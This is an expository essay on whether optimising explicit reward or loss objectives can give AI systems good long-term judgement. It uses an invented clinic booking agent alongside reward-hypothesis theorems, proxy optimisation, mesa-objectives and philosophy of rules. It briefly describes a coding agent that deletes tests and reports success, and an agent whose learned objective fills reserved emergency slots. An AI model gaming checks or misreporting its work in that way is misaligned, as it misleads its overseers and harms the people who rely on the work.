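# Can Optimising an Explicit Objective Give AI Systems Good Long-Term Judgement?

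## What the question asks

Developers build most modern AI systems by optimisation. They choose a rule that gives a system's behaviour a numerical score, and a training algorithm adjusts the system in many small steps to raise or lower that score. The method has worked best where success is easy to state and check, such as passing a program's tests, winning a game or proving a theorem. Companies now also give AI systems work without such a clear test of success, such as advising on health or running a project for months. The worth of a decision in this work may depend on circumstances nobody listed in advance, and may become clear only much later. Critics of optimisation argue that no numerical target captures the judgement such work requires. Its defenders reply that a rich enough target could express any coherent aim, or that training on a simple target can produce judgement that the target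 doesn't specify.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), in which the leading AI developer Anthropic describes how it intends its Claude models to behave, generally favours cultivating good values and judgement over laying down strict rules. It acknowledges that judgement is harder to predict and evaluate, though it can handle situations that the writers of rules did not foresee. Since Claude is a product of training, any judgement it has must somehow come from a numerical process.

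### Objectives, losses and rewards

An objective is a rule that gives every outcome or behaviour a number, which someone wants to make as large or as small as possible. *Limits of Optimization* (Carissimo and Korecki, 2023) defines optimising as choosing from a set M an object x such that f(x) ≥ f(m) for every m in M, where f is the objective. This requires that any two objects in M be comparable under f, and that somebody settle on f before the search starts. Carissimo and Korecki regard settling on f as a choice about values that the optimisation itself cannot supply.

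A loss function is an objective for training in which lower numbers are better. Suppose a clinic wants to predict how long an appointment will last from the number of complaints a patient lists when booking. Its model is very simple:

predicted minutes = w × number of complaints

Training can change only w. The clinic has records of two patients. One listed a single complaint and stayed 12 minutes; the other listed two and stayed 20. The loss is the average squared error. With w = 8 the model predicts 8 and 16 minutes, both four minutes short, so the loss is (4² + 4²) / 2 = 16. The algorithm moves w a little in the direction that reduces the loss, to 9.2, where the loss is 5.2. Two more steps take w to 9.8 and 10.1, and the loss to 2.5 and then about 1.8. Further training can bring the loss no lower than 1.6, which it reaches at w = 10.4.

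Large language models are first trained in much the same way, with billions of adjustable numbers in place of w and a loss that measures how badly the model predicted the next piece of a text. Developers then add other training signals. In *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, Zhou, Chen and He (2026) list imitation of human-written examples, scores learned from human preferences, automatic checks of code and mathematics, and success at long tasks. They remark that next-word prediction teaches a model which text is likely, which is different from teaching it which behaviour is appropriate.

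For a system that acts, developers usually work with a reward, a number the system receives for what it does, and train it to increase the total it can expect. What the training shapes is a policy, the system's rule for choosing an action in each situation. (Whether every goal fits this form, as the so-called reward hypothesis holds, is a dispute of its own.)

Take an invented case. A clinic hands its appointment book to an AI agent for a year. The agent reads requests, offers slots, moves bookings and sends reminders, and its reward each week is the number of patients seen. Over the year its score is

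R = r₁ + r₂ + … + r₅₂

where r₁ is the count for the first week, and so on. One policy would be to offer everybody the earliest free slot with any clinician. Another would hold patients with long-term illnesses for the clinician who knows them, provided the wait is short. Say the earliest-slot policy gets 200 patients a week through the door and the policy of waiting for a familiar clinician gets 194. Over the year the totals are 10,400 and 10,088, and training on this reward will favour the earliest slot.

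Nobody at the clinic measures continuity of care, meaning how often a patient sees someone who already knows their history, or whether the receptionists and nurses trust the diary enough to work from it and to speak up when it is wrong. Carissimo and Korecki name trust among the values that may not be quantifiable unless someone models them through things that can be counted. The weekly count is therefore a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something the clinic values and finds harder to measure. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives everyday examples, such as measuring test scores when people care about education, or steps walked when they care about health. A proxy bears some relation to the value behind it, but hard optimisation can weaken that relation. The clinic's count still matters, because the 312 extra appointments are for patients with real complaints, and a manager who dismissed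 them for the sake of continuity would also be judging badly.

### What would count as good judgement

Good judgement over a year of bookings has at least four parts: context, values, time horizon and systemic effects. Context matters because moving a routine check-up is trivial unless the patient's last blood test was abnormal. Values matter because speed, continuity, fairness between patients and staff workload conflict, and there is no obvious way to trade one against another. The horizon is how far ahead the agent counts consequences, such as a follow-up that slips in March and may lead to a hospital admission in October. Systemic effects are the effects of the agent's choices on people who never asked it for anything, which sometimes affect the agent in turn. For example, if patients find that they never see the same doctor twice, some will stop booking follow-ups, which changes the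 appointments the agent has to schedule.

In *Architectural Wisdom*, Chang (2026) divides the question a little differently. Chang argues that designers should fix three things before a system acts: the horizon over which consequences count, the boundary around the people whose consequences count, and the point past which nobody can undo or make good a loss. None of these may silently drop to zero. In Chang's example, a coding agent told to clean up a software repository deletes the tests, removes awkward files and reports success. The repository may look tidier, but its later maintainers have lost the tests used to find faults. Chang explicitly does not claim that the framework makes a machine wise in the human sense, and leaves empirical validation to later work. For now, the framework is useful for its vocabulary, particularly because irreversibility is easy to forget when thinking only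 about how far ahead to look.

Zhou and colleagues offer something closer to a test, with a definition of what they call operational judgement. A system has it in a given context if it can identify which objectives apply, notice where they conflict, respect the constraints that cannot be traded off, gauge its own uncertainty, choose the right kind of action, and give a short reason or pass the matter on when needed. The kinds of action include answering, acting, asking a question, refusing, handing over to a person and doing nothing.

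Suppose a patient at the clinic asks to postpone a wound check by a few days. His surgeon wants it done within the week, and the only other slot that week belongs to another patient. The weekly count, the surgeon's deadline and the other patient's claim to the slot all matter here, and they conflict. The agent should not give up the deadline for a fuller diary, but it cannot know whether a two-day delay would be harmless. An agent with operational judgement would ask a nurse, briefly explaining why, and leave both bookings unchanged until it had an answer.

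Zhou and colleagues define judgement by behaviour. A system meets their definition if it reliably acts as if it had correctly identified, ranked and applied the relevant objectives and constraints, even if it has no human-like moral understanding. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith's definition is far more demanding. He describes judgement as "dispassionate, deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action", and argues that computers as now conceived do only "reckoning", a calculating rationality that falls far short of it. Pamuk (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*, finds Smith's conception highly idealised. Pamuk argues that it may be a suitable standard for intelligence, but that its implications for when and how to deploy AI are less clear than Smith suggests.

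That seems right for the clinic. Its managers could accept Smith's whole account and still not know whether to let the agent move a wound check, but they could test the agent on fifty such requests and count its mistakes. However, the word "correctly" in the behavioural definition presupposes a standard from outside the system, and Zhou and colleagues concede that they have not worked out who has the authority to set it. The definition also takes one context at a time, while long-term judgement has to cover the sequence of decisions as well. A booking agent could make ten thousand decisions that each look reasonable and still leave the clinic with hardly any patients who have a regular doctor by the end of the year.

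### Three questions that people run together

Asking whether an optimised objective can give good judgement is asking at least three things:

1. Expression: does any rule exist, however complicated, that would always give the better-judged behaviour the better number?
2. Specification: could anyone write that rule down, or learn it from data about what people choose and approve?
3. Training: would a system trained on a particular objective actually come to have the judgement?

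Whether an explicit objective can express good long-term judgement depends on mathematics and on what values are like. A suitable objective might exist even if nobody could ever find it, or there might be none. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) cite experiments in which people's choices systematically break the axioms of expected-utility theory, the standard account of consistent choice. They conclude that even a single person rarely has a coherent utility function for an objective to match. This evidence does not settle whether a suitable objective exists, because someone who chooses inconsistently might still recognise good judgement in others.

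The clinic's managers would have difficulty specifying the objective. They could add terms to the reward for continuity and waiting times and still leave out the patient who wants a different doctor for reasons she would rather not give. Maier and colleagues describe human preferences as vague, dependent on context and undefined in many edge cases, and they infer that a written objective will always differ from the true goal. Developers often try to learn the objective instead, by training a second model to predict which answers people will prefer and using its scores as the reward. But the second model is trained on limited data, so it too is a proxy.

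Maier and colleagues give the name Objective Satisfaction Assumption to the often unstated belief that a trained model is the best possible solution to its training problem on all the cases it will be used on. To show why this assumption fails, they split the gap between the trained model and that best solution into three parts.

excess loss = optimisation error + estimation error + approximation error

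The appointment-length model has all three kinds of error. If the clinic stops training at w = 10.1, the remaining distance to 10.4 is optimisation error. Estimation error arises because the model is fitted to two patients rather than to everyone who will ever book. The model also has only a single multiplier for the number of complaints, so it cannot represent four minutes plus eight per complaint, which would have fitted both patients exactly. The resulting shortfall is approximation error.

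Maier and colleagues treat each part as zero or more, but the optimisation part can be negative on new cases. If all the other patients need exactly ten minutes per complaint, the 10.1 from unfinished training predicts better than the 10.4 from full training. Their conclusion that realistic training does not reach the exact optimum still stands, but it leaves open how close to the optimum a system must come to judge well.

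The answers to the three questions are more independent than people in this dispute usually assume. Proving that some objective expresses good judgement does not show how to write it, and even a perfectly written objective does not guarantee that a system trained on it will have good judgement. A system might also acquire good judgement from an objective that does not come close to expressing it. A critic who shows that next-word prediction contains no notion of prudence has therefore not yet shown that a model trained on it will be imprudent.

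### The training objective, the goal and the metric

A similar confusion surrounds the word "objective". Maier and colleagues note that researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains systems on rewards, commonly describe their agents as having the goal of maximising reward. That treats what the developers trained on as if it were what the system pursues. Hubinger, van Merwijk, Mikulik and colleagues (2019) distinguish the two in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call the objective used in training the base objective. If the trained system is itself an optimiser, searching among options by its own criterion, they call that criterion its mesa-objective. Outer alignment is the problem of matching the base objective to what the programmers intended, and inner alignment is the problem of matching the mesa-objective to the base objective.

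Suppose the clinic's supplier trained the booking agent in a simulator, where the reward was the weekly count and filling every gap in the diary always raised it. The agent might have learned to fill gaps rather than to maximise the count, and nobody could have told the difference in the simulator. Then the clinic starts to keep a few slots empty each morning for emergencies, and the agent fills them. When the emergencies arrive, the morning overruns, staff cancel the afternoon appointments, and the count falls, so the agent does badly even by the reward it was trained on.

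It is uncertain how literally to take talk of such a goal. "The agent's goal" may only be a convenient summary of what the agent tends to do. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of research priorities, says that scientists still largely don't understand what coherent goals, if any, today's most advanced systems have. It adds that, in practice, most alignment research works on whether a system behaves as its makers intend.

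The evaluation metric is the number people use to decide whether the system is any good. The clinic's managers might use the same weekly count that the supplier trained on, or they might check something the agent was never rewarded for, such as how many patients saw their usual clinician. The second kind of measure can reveal a failure that the reward hides, but it stays independent only while nobody optimises for it. If the managers try twenty versions of the agent and keep the one with the most patients seeing their usual clinician, that measure has become an objective too, even if it never entered the training code.

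## What a single score can and cannot express

The clinic's weekly count is a crude objective, and its failures need not trouble a defender of optimisation much. Somebody chose badly, and a better rule may exist. The computer scientist Richard Sutton gave this confidence a general form in 2004, in what researchers now call the reward hypothesis. It holds that one can adequately describe any goal or purpose as maximising the expected total of a single number that an agent receives as it goes along. (The later slogan "reward is enough" concerns whether maximising reward could produce intelligence, which is a separate matter.)

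*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact conditions under which Sutton's hypothesis holds. It defines a goal as a set of preferences over histories, which are full sequences of what an agent observed and did. The booking agent's history is every request it read and every slot it gave. An agent's choices rarely fully determine what happens, so the preferences must also cover gambles over histories, such as a 90% chance of a smooth week and a 10% chance of a cancelled afternoon. Each policy produces such a gamble. Someone with the goal prefers one policy to another if, from some date onwards, they always prefer the gamble it produces. The definition therefore covers both goals with a deadline and goals that never end.

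### Four axioms and a utility

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out four axioms that determine which preferences between gambles a single score can reproduce.

Completeness requires the clinic's managers to hold, for any two gambles A and B, that A is at least as good as B, that B is at least as good as A, or both, in which case they are indifferent. Let A be a year in which the clinic sees 10,400 patients, most of whom see whichever clinician is free, and B a year in which it sees 10,088, most of whom see someone they know. The managers may prefer either year or be equally happy with both, but they may not say that the two cannot be compared. Philosophers who think that some values share no common measure reject this axiom. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a designer who writes down a reward has accepted the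 axiom, knowingly or not.

Transitivity rules out cycles. If the managers prefer the earliest-slot policy to holding slots for familiar clinicians, and prefer holding slots to a telephone queue, they must prefer the earliest-slot policy to the queue. If they preferred the queue, no set of scores could represent their preferences, because the queue would have to score both lower and higher than the earliest-slot policy.

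Independence means that mixing the same third option into both sides of a choice must not change which side is preferred. A is at least as good as B if and only if a coin that gives A on heads and C on tails is at least as good as an equally weighted coin that gives B on heads and C on tails. In Bowling and colleagues' example, someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a chance of an apple to the same chance of a banana, if they get chocolate otherwise in both cases.

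Even an ordinary kind of goal breaks this. For example, the clinic might want to see as many patients as it can, provided it expects to miss no more than one urgent case a week.

| Plan | Expected patients | Expected missed urgent cases |
|---|---|---|
| A | 180 | 1 |
| B | 200 | 2 |
| C | 150 | 0 |
| A or C, on a fair coin | 165 | 0.5 |
| B or C, on a fair coin | 175 | 1 |

The managers prefer A to B because B breaks their limit. When each is mixed with C, both gambles stay within the limit, and more patients are seen under the one containing B, so the managers now prefer that one. Bowling and colleagues use the same kind of reversal to show why goals that constrain an expected total can violate the axioms.

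Continuity requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, there is some probability p at which the managers are indifferent between B and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. Let A be a week with 200 patients, B a week with 190, and C a week in which a patient dies because nobody offered her an urgent slot. Under continuity, some nonzero chance of the death is small enough for the ten extra patients to balance it. A manager who says that no chance is small enough breaks the axiom. A clinic that took this refusal literally could never see one more patient if doing so added any risk of such a death.

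Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences obey all four axioms if and only if a utility function u represents them. This function assigns a number to every history, and the preferred gamble is always the one with the higher expected utility. The preferences determine u except for its zero point and unit of measurement.

This already gives the defender a good deal. To turn the utility into a reward, pay the agent at each step for the change in utility that the step brings:

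r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Here h is the history so far, t is the latest step (what the agent has just observed and done), and h·t is the history with that step added. Say a patient's record has utility 0 at the start, then 3, 5 and 4 after three visits. The rewards are the changes in utility, 3, 2 and −1, which add up to 4, the utility of the whole record. This holds for a history of any length, so maximising expected total reward is the same as maximising expected utility. On this reading, the reward hypothesis is almost trivially true of every goal that obeys the four axioms.

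The reward for a step depends on everything that came before it. Giving a patient the 9.30 slot with a new doctor might earn 2 in one history and −5 in another where she has already explained her illness to four strangers. Bowling and colleagues note that computing such a reward can require complete memory of the history, which a limited agent, or a limited person watching it, may not have. If the booking agent makes 10,000 bookings in a year and has only two choices for each, the number of possible histories has more than 3,000 digits, so no one could list their utilities. For some goals, a short summary of the history is enough, such as a running count of cancellations, but the four axioms don't guarantee that such a summary exists.

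### From the whole history to the latest step

Most reinforcement learning uses a simpler kind of reward, which depends only on the latest step. Researchers call it a Markov reward. To find out which goals it can express, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal indifference. It involves a discount γ(t), a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the value of what follows counts after step t. Now write t·A for step t followed by whatever A brings. For every step t and all gambles A and B, the person with the goal must be indifferent between two mixtures:

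- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and B otherwise
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and A otherwise

Suppose γ(t) = 1, and let t be a routine week, A a good month and B a bad month. One fair coin flip gives either the routine week followed by the good month, or the bad month straight away. Another gives either the routine week followed by the bad month, or the good month straight away. Both offer an even chance of a good or a bad month, with the routine week delaying one of them. The axiom requires the managers not to care which month it delays. For other discounts, putting t before A and B must multiply the strength of the preference between them by γ(t), so what happened at t may weaken a preference about the future but may not reverse it.

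The step from here to a reward is short. Take a history h in place of A and the empty history, in which nothing has happened yet, in place of B. Set the utility of the empty history to 0 and let r(t) be the utility of step t alone. The utility of a gamble is its expected utility, so the two mixtures must have equal averages, and multiplying through by 1 + γ(t) leaves

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

The utility of a history is therefore the reward for its first step plus the discounted utility of the rest. If three weeks have rewards of 200, 190 and 210, and the discount is always 0.9, the utility is 200 + 0.9 × (190 + 0.9 × 210) = 541.1. With a discount of 1, the utility is 600, the total that the clinic's supplier used.

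Bowling and colleagues prove in their Markov reward theorem that preferences can be expressed as a discounted sum of rewards if and only if they satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence, continuity and temporal indifference. The discount may differ from step to step, so the theorem covers more preferences than the single fixed discount common in practice can express. They have also published a version of the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof, and an efficient algorithm that constructs the reward and discount from preferences known to obey the axioms.

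"Settling the Reward Hypothesis" presents its result as neither a confirmation nor a refutation of Sutton's hypothesis. It also distinguishes a goal from the behaviour of whoever pursues it, so inconsistent choices alone do not count against the hypothesis.

### A task that needs a memory

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) starts with the behaviour a designer wants. The designer, Alice, knows which policies she would accept from a learning agent, Bob, and must find a reward that makes exactly those policies best. In one task, Bob must "always move the same direction" on a grid. His state, the information on which his reward and next move may depend, is his position. Alice would accept always left, always right, always up or always down, but no reward based on his latest step makes those four policies better than all the others.

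Suppose, for example, that a patient needs two appointments. Either Dr Lee or Dr Shah could take each one, but the clinic wants the same doctor for both. The reward may depend on which appointment it is and which doctor takes it.

- Lee then Lee must score higher than Lee then Shah, so at the second appointment Lee must earn more than Shah.
- Shah then Shah must score higher than Shah then Lee, so at the second appointment Shah must earn more than Lee.

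No choice of numbers can make both true. The goal violates temporal indifference because the first appointment reverses the preference about the second.

Continuity of care, which the clinic's managers failed to measure, has this structure. A reward based only on the latest step can still express it if that step includes the right information. If the patient's file records the last doctor's name, a reward of 1 for seeing the same doctor again and 0 otherwise expresses the goal exactly. Bowling and colleagues mention later work by Abel and others in which adding similar information to the state resolves this type of counterexample. They also extend their theorem to rewards that a designer computes from a fuller record than the agent sees.

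Another of the 2021 counterexamples seems to arise only from a definition. Alice accepts one policy and rejects another, but the two differ only in what Bob would do in a state he never reaches. No reward can rank one above the other, and Bowling and colleagues see no reason why it should, since the two policies produce identical histories.

Abel and colleagues also tested how common inexpressible tasks are. They drew random sets of acceptable policies in tiny environments, typically with four states and three actions, and checked 200 sets per setting. In nearly all settings, some sets had no matching reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. This is fair evidence that the failures are not confined to hand-made examples, but weaker evidence about the goals people have, since people don't choose goals by drawing policies at random. Abel and colleagues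 also proved that, for any finite environment and task of this sort, an efficient algorithm either finds a suitable reward or establishes that none exists, which is more useful in practice than the experiments.

### Several objectives at once

The clinic has several aims, and the obvious way to handle them is scalarisation, which means combining them into one number. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, asked when this works. They start from k separate rewards and any rule for ranking policies by the expected totals of those rewards. If a single latest-step reward reproduces the ranking in the same environment, they prove, then a weighted sum of the original rewards does so too:

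R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + … + wₖRₖ(s, a)

where s is the state, a is the action and the weights w are fixed numbers. They compare the result to a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955, under which a group's utility must, given certain assumptions, be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Any rule that isn't equivalent to fixed weights is out of reach, and this excludes several that a careful manager might want.

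A worst-case rule judges each policy by its lowest expected total on any of the rewards. Suppose one policy scores 10 for speed and 0 for continuity, another scores 0 and 10, and a compromise scores 5 on both. The worst-case rule ranks the compromise first. Any weighted sum gives the compromise the average of the other two policies' scores, so the compromise can never beat both. A weighted sum can match the worst-case rule only in the degenerate case where one reward is always the lowest and the others never matter.

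A single score can't express a threshold rule either, for a similar reason. Suppose the managers want continuity to reach a score of 7 and, once it has, care only about speed. A weighted sum gives as much credit for raising continuity from 8 to 9 as for raising it from 6 to 7, but the managers place no value on the increase from 8 to 9. The exceptions are degenerate cases in which every policy reaches the threshold, none gets above it, or the two rewards rank policies identically.

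Under strict priority, often called lexicographic preference, the clinic compares policies on safety and uses speed only to break ties. It might try to approximate this with a very large weight, say by subtracting a million points for each urgent case missed and adding one point for each patient seen. A policy that sees one more patient but adds a one-in-ten-million chance of a missed case then gains 1 point and loses an expected 0.1, so it gets a higher score even though strict priority rules it out. With a larger weight, the same conflict arises at smaller probabilities. Skalse and Abate prove that no single latest-step reward reproduces strict priority unless the rewards being prioritised are trivial, equivalent or exact opposites of one another.

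It is less clear how much this matters at the clinic. If the clinic were choosing from a finite list of policies, a large enough weight on safety would rank them all correctly, because the differences in safety could not be arbitrarily small. But the managers would need to know those differences beforehand to pick the weight.

A score that depends on more of the past still cannot express all of these goals. In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of stating an objective, including arbitrary scores for whole histories. They show that even those scores cannot express the aim of making an event happen with at least a 50% probability while being indifferent to any further increase. A score that encourages the event must give it more points than the alternatives, so raising its probability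 always raises the expected score.

Subramani and colleagues prove that some strict-priority orderings can't be represented by any function from policies to real numbers, even though they can be stated in a sentence. For example, an ordering might rank policies by safety first and use speed only to break ties. If safety varies continuously, a single score would need a separate interval of the number line for each level of safety, to rank the speeds within that level. There are more levels of safety than separate intervals that fit on the line.

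### Risk, and keeping a way back

Skalse and Abate next consider caution. A policy that reliably earns a reward of 5 may be preferable to one that earns 11 half the time and 0 otherwise, even though the gamble's expected reward is higher, at 5.5. Economists usually model such caution with a curved utility function, in which each extra unit of reward adds a little less utility than the one before. If utility is the square root of reward, the certain 5 has a utility of about 2.24 and the gamble has an expected utility of about 1.66, so the cautious policy is preferred.

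Changing the numbers is therefore enough for a single choice, but not for a sequence of choices. Suppose the agent has already earned 100 and wants to maximise the expected square root of its final total. The safe option now gives √105, about 10.25, while the gamble averages √111 and √100, about 10.27, so the agent should gamble. The right choice depends on what the agent has accumulated, which a reward for the latest step can't reflect unless the state includes the running total. Skalse and Abate prove that if two latest-step rewards rank all conceivable histories the same way, and the discount is at least 0.5, then their totals differ only by a change of scale and starting point, so one can't be a curved function of the other, such as its square root.

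The word "conceivable" matters because many histories can never occur in a particular environment. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that some environments permit a curved version, but argue that building one would take detailed knowledge of the environment and that it would not carry over to another. The square-root goal also has a utility over whole histories, so it breaks only one of the five axioms, temporal indifference. Other kinds of caution break independence, and a running total would not make those expressible.

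They then turn to tasks about what an agent could do, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". The agent need not return, as long as it could. At the clinic, this might mean never rearranging the diary so that a patient could no longer see her own doctor that week, even if she never asks to.

Whether return is possible depends on how the environment works, which an ordinary reward does not take as an input. For any one known environment, a designer could list the states from which return is possible and penalise all the others. Skalse and Abate prove that this always works, but that no single reward works in every environment, except for tasks that never really depended on what was possible. They find the list unsatisfactory because people use reinforcement learning largely for environments they don't yet understand. This practical objection is weaker if the clinic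 knows its own diary well.

### How far the proofs reach

An earlier workshop version of this work had a blunter title, *The Reward Hypothesis is False*. That conclusion depends on Skalse and Abate's demanding standard for expressing a task, which requires a reward to rank every possible policy correctly, including all the bad ones.

The problem would nearly disappear if the reward only had to make the right policy optimal. Suppose a policy is deterministic (it always does the same thing in the same state) and stationary (its choice depends only on the current state). A reward of 0 for each action the policy would take and −1 for any other action makes that policy optimal. So if good judgement at the clinic amounts to one right action in each fully described situation, a latest-step reward for it exists.

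That reward is little help, because nobody could write it without already knowing the right action in every situation. Skalse and Abate also have good reason to ask that a reward rank flawed policies correctly, since training in complex environments seldom finds the best policy. The 0-or-−1 reward ranks flawed policies badly. An agent that turns away one emergency scores −1, while an agent that twice offers a slot ten minutes later than ideal scores −2, so training would favour the agent that turned away the emergency.

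Even so, most training does not need a complete ordering of policies. A reward that misplaced two hopeless policies but ranked all the plausible ones correctly would fail the test, yet it might serve the clinic very well. Skalse and Abate leave for further work the question of how much is lost when one reward approximates a richer goal. Until someone measures that loss, their theorems show that a mismatch exists, but not that it is large.

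A goal can still be reachable even if no latest-step reward expresses it. Researchers have built algorithms for strict priority, constraints and some kinds of caution. Skalse and Abate explain that if a rule for combining several expected totals is smooth enough, a training algorithm can follow its slope directly. They give smoothed versions of the worst-case rule and of a rule that counts how many thresholds a policy reaches. They are unsure whether the clinic's threshold rule, which turns to speed once continuity is high enough, can be smoothed without knowing beforehand how low continuity could fall. For tasks about keeping a way back, they only sketch a method, which they did not build or test. The agent would also learn to estimate how well it could still do at certain side tasks, such as returning to the start, and its reward would depend on those estimates.

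Theoretical work has moved in the same direction. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) offers axioms for decision problems with strict priorities. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) surveys languages for stating goals and lists average reward, risk-sensitive goals and constrained goals as more expressive than a Markov reward. All three still permit dynamic programming, the standard method of building a long plan out of the best shorter ones. The survey lists the computational properties of satisficing, which means accepting anything good enough, as unknown.

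Subramani and colleagues found that several practical formalisms can each express goals that the others cannot. They suspect that the most expressive formalisms are intractable to optimise in general, but they did not systematically study the trade-off between expressiveness and tractability.

These results prove a narrow version of the critics' claim that objectives cannot capture judgement. A single reward for the latest step, computed from a fixed description of the situation, cannot rank behaviour in the way many sensible goals require, including goals that involve thresholds, priorities or past dealings. This matters in practice because, according to Skalse and Abate, most algorithms that learn a reward from people assume this kind of reward.

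The broad version does not follow. A worst-case rule or a limit on missed emergencies is as explicit as a weekly count, and a program can optimise it. The theorems also do not rule out an objective that rewards the behaviour Zhou and colleagues count as judgement, such as asking a nurse or declining to act, because asking and declining are actions in a history. But to write such an objective, somebody must know that the last doctor's name belongs in the file, or where to set the threshold for continuity. The clinic's managers can therefore repair only the omissions they have noticed.

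The defenders claim that a rich enough objective can express any coherent goal. If "coherent" means obeying von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, this follows from their theorem, but the theorem does not show that good judgement is coherent in that sense. A manager who gives one goal strict priority over another violates continuity, and one who sets a limit on expected harm violates independence, yet both can state exactly what they want and have an algorithm pursue it. Violations of completeness are harder to accommodate. The ranking rules studied by Skalse and Abate, and by Subramani and colleagues, all rank one policy above the other or treat them as equal, for every pair of policies. None of these rules can therefore represent a manager who thinks that two good years at the clinic cannot be ranked and are not equally good either.

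## Why the right action changes with context

Somebody had to think of putting the last doctor's name in the patient's file, and critics of optimisation argue that this kind of work never finishes. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Which action is right depends on features of the situation.
2. An objective can rank actions differently in two situations only if it represents some feature in which the situations differ.
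3. For any finite list of features, some pair of situations matches on the whole list and still calls for different actions.
4. So an objective that represents only a finite list of features will misjudge some situations.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it doesn't establish how often the misjudged situations arise or how much harm the mistakes do. A clinic, for example, could accept an objective that misjudged one routine check-up a century.

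### Two callers and one phone number

Zhou and colleagues prove the smallest case of the argument, illustrated here with invented numbers. Someone logs in to the clinic's booking page and asks what phone number it has on file for a patient. The agent can give out the number or ask for the patient's permission first. Its objective scores both actions for helpfulness and politeness, and neither action's scores depend on who is asking.

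| Action | Helpfulness | Politeness |
|---|---|---|
| Give out the number | 9 | 5 |
| Ask first | 5 | 6 |

Let h be the weight on helpfulness and p the weight on politeness. Giving out the number scores 9h + 5p and asking first scores 5h + 6p, so giving scores higher only when 4h > p. The agent should give the number to the person it belongs to, which requires 4h > p, but ask first when a stranger requests it, which requires 4h < p. No weights satisfy both conditions. With both weights at 1, giving scores 14 and asking scores 11, so the agent gives the number to strangers. If p is raised to 5, asking scores 35 and giving scores 34, so when a patient requests her own number, the agent asks her permission before giving it.

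Because these two scores are the same for both callers, any formula that uses only them, however complex, must rank the two actions the same way for both.

Zhou and colleagues accept the obvious reply that the missing variable can be added. Suppose a third score, with a weight of −10, is 1 if the number would reach someone other than its owner without permission and 0 otherwise. With the other weights at 1, giving the number to its owner still scores 14, giving it to a stranger scores 4, and asking scores 11 in both cases. The agent therefore gives the number to its owner and asks when the caller is a stranger. A defender might instead say that giving the number to a stranger should never have scored 9 for helpfulness, but that change also makes the objective depend on who is calling.

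Then a paramedic asks for the number of an unconscious patient's husband, and she could die while the clinic waits for permission. The clinic adds a variable for emergencies. Some months later, a violent former partner gets the number by claiming to be a paramedic. The clinic can add another variable for that case too. Zhou and colleagues think the hard part is deciding which variables to include, and that the weights are secondary. The critics need the stronger claim that the repairs never end, and no number of examples can establish that.

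### Does the list ever end?

Aristotle made this claim in *The Nicomachean Ethics*, where he held that practical wisdom requires knowledge of general truths and particular facts, but especially particular facts. Someone who knows that light meat is wholesome, but not which meats are light, will cure fewer people than someone who knows only that chicken is wholesome. In the chapter *Prudence compared with statesmanship and other forms of knowledge*, he adds that the young can master geometry but not practical wisdom, because familiarity with particular facts takes years of experience.

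Aristotle's chapter *Of equity* applies this to law. Every law is general, but on some matters no general statement is correct. Aristotle attributes this defect to the nature of human action rather than to the law or the lawgiver. The remedy is to correct the law as the lawgiver would have done if present, much as masons on Lesbos used a lead ruler that bent to the shape of each stone. To correct its instructions in this way, a booking agent would need some understanding of their purpose.

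The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that language also leaves such lists unfinished. He imagined a rule against taking vehicles into a public park, in a passage that Fuller (1958) set out to answer in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*. The rule plainly forbids a car, but it is unclear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, describes Hart's picture as a core of clear applications with a penumbra of uncertainty around it. Hart called this feature of rules open texture. The clinic's rule against giving patients' details to outsiders has it too. A journalist is plainly an outsider, but it is unclear whether a grown-up son who collects his mother's prescriptions is one.

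Fuller, as Schauer reports his view, thought that the language of a rule could never settle a case by itself, even in the core. If local patriots wanted to mount a wartime truck in the park as a memorial, the truck would be a vehicle by anyone's definition, yet it is far from obvious that the rule should keep it out. If Hart is right, an AI's written objective can handle most of the clinic's day and needs help only with odd cases, but if Fuller is right, even the easy cases depend on a sense of purpose that the words do not supply.

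According to *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language*, Hart considered open texture an advantage because it lets people interpret a rule reasonably when they meet a problem its makers could not have foreseen. This requires competent interpreters. Hart says in his chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* that law works only where people widely share an ability to recognise particular acts and circumstances as instances of its general terms.

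McDowell (1979) states the critics' premise most directly in *Virtue and Reason*. McDowell argues that however subtle a moral code is, there will be cases where applying it mechanically seems wrong even to the person who wrote it, and not necessarily because that person has changed their mind. Philosophers call this uncodifiability. McDowell thinks it also rules out ranking one's concerns in advance, even with a separate ranking for each type of situation. On this view, someone who misses a party to comfort a friend does so because the friend's trouble stands out that evening as the fact that matters.

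McDowell uses an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein to challenge the common feeling that consistent judgement must have a formula behind it, even if nobody can state it. A pupil told to keep adding 2 writes 2, 4, 6 and so on correctly up to 1000, then continues 1004, 1008. The pupil's answers up to 1000 fit both the intended rule and some other rule, so even in arithmetic, no finite run of correct answers shows that a particular formula was guiding the pupil. Yet people do learn to carry on correctly from a few examples and some explanation. McDowell attributes this to a common human nature and shared ways of living, and finds it no more mysterious than the idea that pupils guess a hidden formula from the same few examples.

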